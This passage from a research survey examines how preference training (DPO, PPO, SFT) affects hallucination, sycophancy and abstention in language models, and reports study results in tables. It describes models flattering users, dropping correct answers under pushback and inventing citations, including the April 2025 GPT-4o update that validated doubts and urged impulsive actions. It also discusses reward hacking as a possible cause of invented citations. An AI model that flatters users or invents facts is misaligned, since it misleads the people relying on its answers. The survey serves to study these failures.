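The likely reason is the one Schulman gave for SFT. Suppose the search tool finds a minor actor's birthplace, and the model's own biography of that actor leaves it out. DPO rewards the model for naming a birthplace and penalises it for giving only the facts it knew. When the model is later asked about someone else without the search tool, it names a birthplace even if it doesn't know one. SFT on the same biographies did only slight damage, perhaps because it didn't also push the model away from its own answers.

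The pilot doesn't prove this explanation. The two DPO runs started from different SFT models, and in the harmful run the two answers in a pair always came from different sources, so the model could have lowered its loss by learning any difference between those sources. Likelihood displacement may have added to the damage. A better test would use search-aided biographies but remove every claim the model couldn't recall without search.

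Kang and colleagues also saw the problem with PPO, in a milder form, when their reward model had learned from GPT-3.5's answers. Both methods have a similar remedy, which is to rank answers that the model wrote itself. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does this for models that reason before answering. It samples ten answers per prompt, scores them with VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, and discards prompts that yield no suitable pair, which leaves 3,700 pairs.

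In the pilot, DPO on the model's own ranked biographies beat SFT by only 3.7 points, compared with 19 for FactTune's similar recipe. The choice of people may explain much of the gap. FactTune's biographies were of well-known people, while FLAME's test included obscure ones, about whom a model generates fewer true answers to learn from.

### Accuracy alongside other goals

A chat model also has to write stories and follow instructions, so Lin and colleagues next trained Llama 2 70B on a broad mix of prompts. They first identified the prompts that call for facts, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", as opposed to a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

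FLAME treats factual prompts differently in both SFT and DPO. During SFT, the model learns to imitate its own base model's answers to factual prompts and human answers to the rest. For DPO, the model writes four answers to each prompt and ranks them for helpfulness. For factual prompts, a separate checker with a search tool also finds the most and least accurate of the four, which form an extra preference pair. Lin and colleagues dropped this pair if its two answers differed much in helpfulness, so that training for accuracy would not teach the model to be unhelpful.

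The table gives results for biographies. The win rate is against the model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO, on general prompts with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Llama 2 70B | Win rate | FActScore | True / false facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with worked examples | – | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 |
| Ordinary SFT | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT and ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
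| Ordinary SFT and DPO on accuracy pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| FLAME's SFT | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 66.2% | 33.2 | 23.4 / 43.6 |

Ordinary DPO made answers much more popular but added 8.2 false facts and only 3.5 true ones to each biography. On factual questions from AlpacaEval, it raised the number of false facts per answer from 29.0 to 34.6, but true facts increased faster and the FActScore rose by 3 points. DPO therefore increased hallucination on these questions if measured by the number of false facts, but reduced it if measured by FActScore.

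The full FLAME recipe scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than ordinary training, with no loss of popularity. But FLAME's SFT alone scored 49.5, and its DPO stage then lowered the score to 47.9 by adding more false facts than true ones. The same stage raised the score on the factual AlpacaEval questions from 41.4 to 48.7, so the effect of DPO depended on the kind of question. None of the fine-tuned models matched the base model's 53.1 on biographies, although most stated more true facts.

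Sorting the prompts was worthwhile. When Lin and colleagues added accuracy pairs for every kind of prompt on top of ordinary SFT, FActScore rose by another 1.8 points, but the win rate dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%.

Llama-2-Chat has the highest win rate in the table and the lowest FActScore. In the 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, its 13B version was truthful and informative on 88% of TruthfulQA questions, a much higher share than any of their own models achieved. Its 7B version also did better than SFT on FactTune's biographies of well-known people. The models differ in size, so these scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a chat model can be good at avoiding myths and reliable about famous people while inventing a great deal about obscure ones.

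### Knowledge, shorter answers and vagueness

FactTune's model generated more true facts about people who weren't in its DPO training pairs, so it can't have learned those facts during DPO. More likely, it learned which of the facts it already had were safe to include. The flat MMLU scores after ordinary DPO also suggest that this kind of training adds little knowledge.

FactTune got its best result with Wikipedia as the guide. The model stated about 22 facts per biography, compared with 20 after SFT, so shorter answers don't explain the improvement. With confidence scores as the guide, the total number of facts fell to about 16 and the number of true facts fell slightly, so shorter answers explain part of that result. In FLAME, DPO on accuracy pairs alone removed 2.9 false facts per biography but also 1.3 true ones.

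It is harder to rule out that models score better by being vaguer. FActScore gives "Yo-Yo Ma was born in the 1950s" the same credit as the exact date, so a model can raise its score by replacing dates with decades. Confidence scores reward vagueness even more directly, because a model is more likely to give the same answer 20 times when the question is vague. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, ordinary DPO produced a detailed biography with many errors. The full FLAME recipe, like ordinary SFT, produced a short one, which is an improvement for most readers, though it comes from saying less.

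GPT-4's judgments of fluency are another reason for caution about FactTune. In 100 comparisons with the SFT model, GPT-4 found the Wikipedia version more fluent only 33% of the time, and the confidence version 80%. The training that made the Wikipedia version the most accurate may also have made its prose stilted.

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to state what it is unsure of. GPT-4o checks each claim in the model's answer and prepares two new versions. The better version replaces false claims with admissions such as "I am not sure when she was born". The worse version keeps the false claims and replaces some of the true ones with admissions of doubt. The model first goes through SFT on the better versions. DPO then trains it to prefer the better version to the original answer, and the original to the worse version.

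The table gives results for biographies. The share of true claims leaves out any claim the model marked as uncertain. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Model | Share of definite claims that were true | False claims | True claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 51.9% | 20.4 | 22 |
| After SFT | 58.5% | 11.5 | 16 |
| After SFT and DPO | 71.4% | 4.8 | 12 |
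| Mistral-7B, original | 38.8% | 27.9 | 18 |
| After SFT | 54.5% | 11.4 | 14 |
| After SFT and DPO | 65.4% | 6.5 | 12 |

Llama-3-8B's false claims fell by about three-quarters, but its true claims also fell by nearly half. To see whether the model's doubts were justified, Yang and colleagues turned each claim the model had expressed doubt about into a short question and checked whether it answered wrongly. In the biographies, 69.7% of the doubts were justified after SFT and 70.9% after DPO, so DPO made the model only slightly better at choosing what to doubt. On questions about subjects from real chatbot conversations, the share rose more, from 44.6% to 52.8%.

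Prompting alone achieved some of this. When the researchers showed the original Llama-3-8B ten examples of answers with and without expressions of doubt, 60.6% of its definite claims in biographies were true. On the subjects from real conversations, the prompted model made 2.3 false claims per answer, slightly fewer than the trained model's 2.7.

Models lose true claims partly because DPO makes a rejected answer less likely as a whole, including its accurate sentences. Mask-DPO, a method from 2024, uses labels for smaller parts of an answer. According to Chaduvula and colleagues, it masks parts of the text so that hallucinated content carries less weight in training. This should preserve more true claims, but someone has to check each part of every answer, and the masking makes training more expensive.

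### New topics

Tian and colleagues tested whether FactTune's training carries over between its two subjects. They trained Llama-2-Chat on medical questions and tested it on biographies, then did the reverse.

| Training data for Llama-2-Chat | True share, biographies | True share, medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.4% | 61.9% |
| Same subject as the test | 82.1% | 66.7% |
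| The other subject | 79.6% | 63.5% |

Training on the other subject gave between a third and a half of the usual gain. For medical answers, the number of false facts barely changed (6.69 to 6.66), and the gain came from about two extra true facts per answer. The test sets had only 125 people and 100 medical conditions, so these small differences are uncertain.

FLAME's gains carried over better, probably because its training prompts covered many subjects. Its FActScore was 5.6 points higher than that of ordinary SFT and DPO on biographies, 7.1 points higher on the factual AlpacaEval questions and 6.0 points higher on a third set of questions from several sources.

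F-DPO's results were mixed. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% originally, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The answers came from the benchmark rather than GPT-4o-mini, so this is useful independent evidence, although the multiple-choice version has known faults. SFT on factually correct answers lowered the score to 39.3%, another case where training on true examples made a model less accurate.

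On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, most of F-DPO's advantage over the original models disappeared. The hallucination rate fell in four models and rose in three, mostly by about a percentage point or less. The rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved the most on prompts like those in its training data, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

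## Agreeing with the user: whether preference training makes it worse

The accuracy tests in the previous section mostly used factual questions that didn't reveal what the user believed. Real users often do reveal it, and a model that can answer correctly may still abandon that answer when the user objects. This behavior is called sycophancy, and RLHF is a plausible cause.

### Telling sycophancy from ordinary agreement

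A model is sycophantic when it endorses a false or unsupported claim because the user seems to believe it or want it to be true, even though the user has given no good evidence for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formalizes part of this definition. It sets A(x, y) to 1 if answer y endorses the view expressed in prompt x and to 0 otherwise, then defines a model's sycophancy as the average of A over prompts in which the user's view is false. Taken alone, this average also counts errors the model would have made without hearing the user's view, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

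Polite responses, such as thanking users or acknowledging that they are upset, aren't sycophantic because they don't endorse anything false. Following an instruction isn't sycophantic either. If a user asks for a debate speech arguing that Sydney is Australia's capital, the model isn't presenting the claim as fact when it writes one.

Changing an answer can also be right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish "unsupported yielding" from "rational updating". In their example of yielding, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then switches to "poet" when the user doubts it. In their example of updating, a model names the wrong composer of a violin concerto and corrects itself after the user supplies a reference note. The distinction isn't sharp, because an expert's opinion is some evidence. A model could reasonably give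 up a guess when a professor disagrees, but not an answer it has good reason to be sure of.

The table applies the definition to two users, one right and one wrong, who each suggest a capital of Australia.

| Model's habit | User suggests Canberra | User suggests Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | Right | Wrong |
| Always disagrees | Wrong | Possibly right |
| Knows the answer and keeps to it | Right | Right |

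A test that includes only mistaken users can't distinguish a contrarian model from a well-informed one. Many sycophancy tests have this weakness.

### The early evidence

Perez and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, gave models a short biography of a user followed by a question with two possible answers. In one prompt, a language researcher called Alice disagrees with the claim that most research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees with the claim. A model that ignored users' views would agree with them about half the time.

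Larger models repeated the user's view much more often than smaller ones. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with no RLHF showed the same pattern. Perez and colleagues thought this might be expected, because the web has many discussions between like-minded people.

The result did not hold for every developer's models. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran the language-research questions on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user about 54% of the time, barely above chance, and Leo Gao got 57% for GPT-4's base model. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without PPO, but its fine-tuning examples included model answers that people had rated highly, so human approval may have contributed to its sycophancy.

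Wei, Huang and colleagues found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models increased with both size and instruction tuning, a form of SFT. The models also agreed with wrong sums when the user did, even though they could identify them as wrong.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in more realistic conversations (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

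All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked there for the cause of their agreement with users. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features, and it predicted about 71% of held-out pairs correctly. Any one feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

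Newer measurements also find a weak preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

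| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference is for agreeing with users who are right, which is harmless in itself. Only Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, strongly favours agreement in the last column. Still, a model trained on examples of agreeing with users who are right can learn to agree with users who are wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a model trained to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems also confirmed incorrect ones.

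Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 by sampling 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and keeping the one it scored highest. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but it worked less well than using the same reward model with a request for truthful answers placed before the conversation. Claude 2 itself showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and during that training it became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

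A final test used 266 popular misconceptions to compare answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures probably overstate the everyday problem, because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. They do show what kind of answer a model might produce if it were heavily optimized for approval.

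### How a slight bias can grow

Training can turn a slight majority for a false answer into near-certainty when β is low, as the kangaroo example showed. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens with sycophancy. For a prompt containing a false view, the ideal RLHF model's rate of agreement differs from the reference model's by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the reference model's chance of agreeing with the user. m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over its answers that agree with the user, and m₀ is the same average over its answers that correct the user. Z is the normalizing sum from the derivation of DPO. Sycophancy rises if m₁ is larger than m₀.

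Because the exponential gives great weight to high scores, the average reward can be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 2 the rest of the time. Corrections score far better on average (1 against 0.2), yet the ideal model may still learn to agree:

| Reference model agrees | Ideal model at β = 1 | Ideal model at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
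| 50% | 38% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 96% |

At β = 1, training makes the model less sycophantic. At β = 0.1, the model learns to give almost nothing but the flattering answer that scores 2, which was rare before training. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model confident enough to almost never agree with the user is safe from this amplification. The bottom row shows that this holds only when β is high.

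They then tested real reward models. For each prompt containing a false view, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. They also sampled several answers from an SFT model and kept the highest-scoring one. Larger samples made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher, and less common on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart.

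Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false view. They did not test their version, and it requires a reliable way to detect both the agreement and the falsehood.

AI judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, small Llama models trained with judges that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges that de-emphasized them.

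### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a misconception may rate answers higher when they repeat it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

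The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Like the reward, the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update did not track sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

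This is the best-known real case of approval training going wrong, and it fits the mechanism well. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and published no version of the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it isn't a controlled experiment. The account also shows that a reward can restrain sycophancy, as the primary reward signal apparently had until then.

OpenAI added that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

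### Which stage of training adds it

Some developers now publish versions of their models from each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three such models. Each cell gives the percentage of sycophantic answers from the base model, then after SFT, then after preference training with DPO or a closely related method.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
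|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 66 → 53 → 48 | 78 → 61 → 64 | 59 → 51 → 45 |
| Repeats the user's opinion (Perez's questions) | 71 → 92 → 92 | 72 → 80 → 82 | 72 → 85 → 92 |
| Shields the user's self-image in personal advice | 41 → 77 → 74 | 53 → 84 → 88 | 48 → 75 → 74 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT caused most of the large increases. The largest were on the third test, which counts emotional validation and indirect advice as sycophantic, so some of that rise may be ordinary politeness.

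These results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Other AI models wrote many of the SFT examples, and those models had been through preference training, so they may have passed on sycophancy that came from it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not test for this.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed because they measured two different behaviours. The first is leaning towards a claim that appears in the prompt, which every base model tested did. The second is giving up an answer already stated. After a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while released models gave up more than half of the ones they held least firmly. In Tülu 3, this second behaviour peaked after SFT, and DPO reduced it.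 In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

The base models in Yang and colleagues' first test gave in far more often. In that test, the researchers gave four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last with citations, and scored written answers. Yao and colleagues sent one short objection and measured the probabilities of the answer letters. This difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement.

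In the largest survey, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 30 training histories and found that most models already yielded to users before SFT or preference training. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose sharply when the developers mixed instruction-style data into the later part of pretraining, which may help explain why base models from different companies behave so differently. Between the base model and the released model, the rate at which an opposing opinion overturned the model's answer typically rose or fell by 11 percentage points.

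Preference training can change which questions a model gives in on even when the average rate stays the same. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions the released OLMo 3 7B Instruct would give in on. After they accounted for answers that change without pressure, knowing the model's behavior after SFT removed 53% of the remaining prediction error, while knowing its behavior after DPO removed 92%. Preference training therefore strongly influenced which questions the model gave in on, though it did not create the tendency to give in.

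The effect of model size is no clearer than it was in 2023. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models and reasoning models held their positions better. In debates, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 kept its original stance for an average of 4.9 turns.

### How DPO can spread sycophancy unnoticed

*When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) found sycophancy in Mistral models tuned with DPO instead of RLHF. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, identified one way DPO can increase it. They used 11 objections to challenge models on 1,000 exam questions that all the models had answered correctly. OLMo 3 7B gave up its answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

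Hardly any of the DPO data looked sycophantic. Only 4% of the pairs contained more than one turn, and 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. But in nearly half of the data, a large Qwen model had written every chosen answer and a tiny one every rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in when challenged.

Blank and colleagues retrained the model on that part of the data alone, and it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it gave in 0.6% of the time. This is strong evidence that it matters which answer is labelled as chosen, even when no single pair shows the behaviour. Swapping isn't a practical remedy, though, because it trains the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers.

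Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the student's rate may partly reflect other traits of large models. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO, while six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

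Filtering the data doesn't help much. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) removed 30,000 pairs using a detector of sycophancy in a model's internal state, and sycophancy fell only slightly. Tülu 3's original pairs, which came from a wide mix of models, slightly reduced sycophancy, so using a more varied set of models to produce the pairs seems more promising. None of these experiments used PPO to train a model on the same pairs, so they can't show whether PPO would have done better or worse than DPO.

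### Using DPO against sycophancy

Wei, Huang and colleagues proposed an early remedy using SFT. They generated examples from public language tasks in which the user states an opinion, and trained the model not to let it affect the answer. Ma and colleagues instead used DPO, with pairs built from each model's own behaviour. One set of pairs trained the models to keep a correct answer when the user pushed a wrong one, and another to correct a wrong answer when the user supplied evidence.

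The table shows the change in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions from four datasets. "Firmness" means training on the first set only, and "both" means training on both sets.

| Dataset and training | Yields to a wrong user | Corrects itself given evidence | Accuracy with no user opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, firmness | −26.6 | +0.1 | +5.0 |
| TruthfulQA, both | −20.8 | +11.9 | 0.0 |
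| PopQA (obscure facts), firmness | −41.9 | +9.6 | +7.8 |
| PopQA, both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +5.6 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims), firmness | −32.9 | −53.7 | −7.1 |
| EX-FEVER, both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| AQuA (mathematics), firmness | −25.9 | −18.3 | −5.7 |
| AQuA, both | +11.1 | +7.3 | +0.4 |

DPO reduced sycophancy in all four runs where this model trained on firmness alone. But on claim-checking and mathematics, the model also became more stubborn when it was wrong and less accurate overall. All four runs would have looked successful in a test that included only mistaken users. Training on both sets avoided most of these problems, except in mathematics, where the model yielded more often than before.

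Results for the other models were mixed. After firmness training, Qwen3-8B yielded more often on all four datasets. It had been the most resistant model before training, giving up 17% of its correct answers under pressure, compared with 71% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ma and colleagues saw the same trade-off with SFT on the chosen answers, so DPO is not the cause. They found that many of the same internal components drive both kinds of answer change, which may be why training against one often weakens the other.

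Other methods also risk making models reject correct suggestions from users. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal state to suppress sycophancy can also suppress self-correction, and that the size of this effect depends on how much the model may write before answering. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models respond to correct suggestions, using 1,000 questions that they had first answered wrongly. The user then tentatively suggested the right answer. Models trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method, which was designed to preserve good judgement, accepted it between 65% and 80% of the time, so they still rejected at least a fifth of valid corrections.

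## Training a model to say it does not know

When a model has only guessed at an answer, the user gains little whether it defends the guess or drops it under pressure. "I don't know" would be a better reply, but models often guess instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that later training leaves many in place because the tests developers compete on give no credit for abstaining.

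### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

The first part of the argument compares writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Suppose the statements are about people's birthdays, and half of them have a random wrong date. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

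share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the third term is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small.

If a model has learned 80% of birthdays perfectly and has no information about the rest, it assigns every date the same probability for the remaining people. It therefore misclassifies half of the statements about their birthdays, or 10% of all the statements. By the formula, roughly 20% of the birthdays it writes will be false.

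The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" for every unfamiliar person. But it would no longer match its training text, where people who mention a birthday usually give the date, so δ would be large. The theorem therefore limits only models that stay close to the statistics of their training text, as base models roughly do. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to the common view. A program that answers using a calculator and a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates.

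Facts that appear rarely in the training text are more likely to be unfamiliar to the model. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once is a good estimate of how many are still unseen. Capital cities appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong for lack of examples, and Alpaca's mistake about Tanzania probably came from outdated text instead. Book and article references fit the theory less well, because models are notorious for inventing them even though most published works appear repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks being a poor way to store titles.

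### Tests that reward guessing

The experiments by Gekhman and Kang showed that later training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think developers have little reason to do this. A model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing factual errors.

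OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than the newer model, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison, instructing the models never to abstain. The newer model got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the two had about the same knowledge and differed mainly in how readily they guessed.

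The same paper tests a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows results without and with this check. The scores are the published percentages, and subtracting one from another gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
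| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models, but a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would still leave it out.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not that developers' response to it explains why chat models hallucinate. OpenAI says in its own summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Labelers' preference for confident answers, which *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also cites as a cause, would maintain the incentive even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

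### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it costs 3. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

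| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Without a penalty, guessing always pays. At t = 0.75, a model should keep a 60% guess to itself.

Based on OpenAI's figures, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions at t = 0.5, and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. At t = 0.75, they would score −201 and −56. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score zero, beating both. But neither model had been told about a penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the rule. When they stated it for the four models in the previous table, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 unless they also used the consistency check.

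Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Their rule also sorts each reply into right, wrong or abstained, so it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1932" or for a biography with 30 claims.

### Whether models respond to the penalty

Other studies have found that models respond less to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that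 models' stated confidence stayed about the same as penalties increased, so a rise in stated confidence does not explain why they kept answering.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows how easily researchers can mistake a model's response to wording for a response to risk. Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each after SFT, after preference training and at release. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of factual questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line added, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than a percentage point, and in the wrong direction.

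Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. The models still barely responded to the threshold. Poor self-knowledge can't explain that result, though it may well add to the problem in other cases.

In Moon's comparison of training stages, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 points wider after preference training than after SFT. All four recipes used DPO or a closely related method, so the loss of calibration that OpenAI saw in GPT-4 after RLHF is not unique to PPO.

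Small models may be bad at following this kind of instruction, and large ones can be sensitive to phrasing too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o almost never got Gemma 3 27B to abstain at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%.

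Some evidence suggests that models fail to use information they already have. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at ten models just before they wrote their first word, and compared the score of the best word for starting an answer with that of the best word for abstaining. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the answering word still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier trained on the internal components behind this decision chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

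### Two harder cases for the theory

A confidence threshold can't catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. Hu and colleagues asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this sort, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors don't come from missing a rare fact, so the birthday argument doesn't apply, and a penalty for wrong answers would help only if the model had low confidence in its answer.

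The incentive account also had a mixed result in a test on fabricated citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open models from different stages of training. A third of the questions had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 points.

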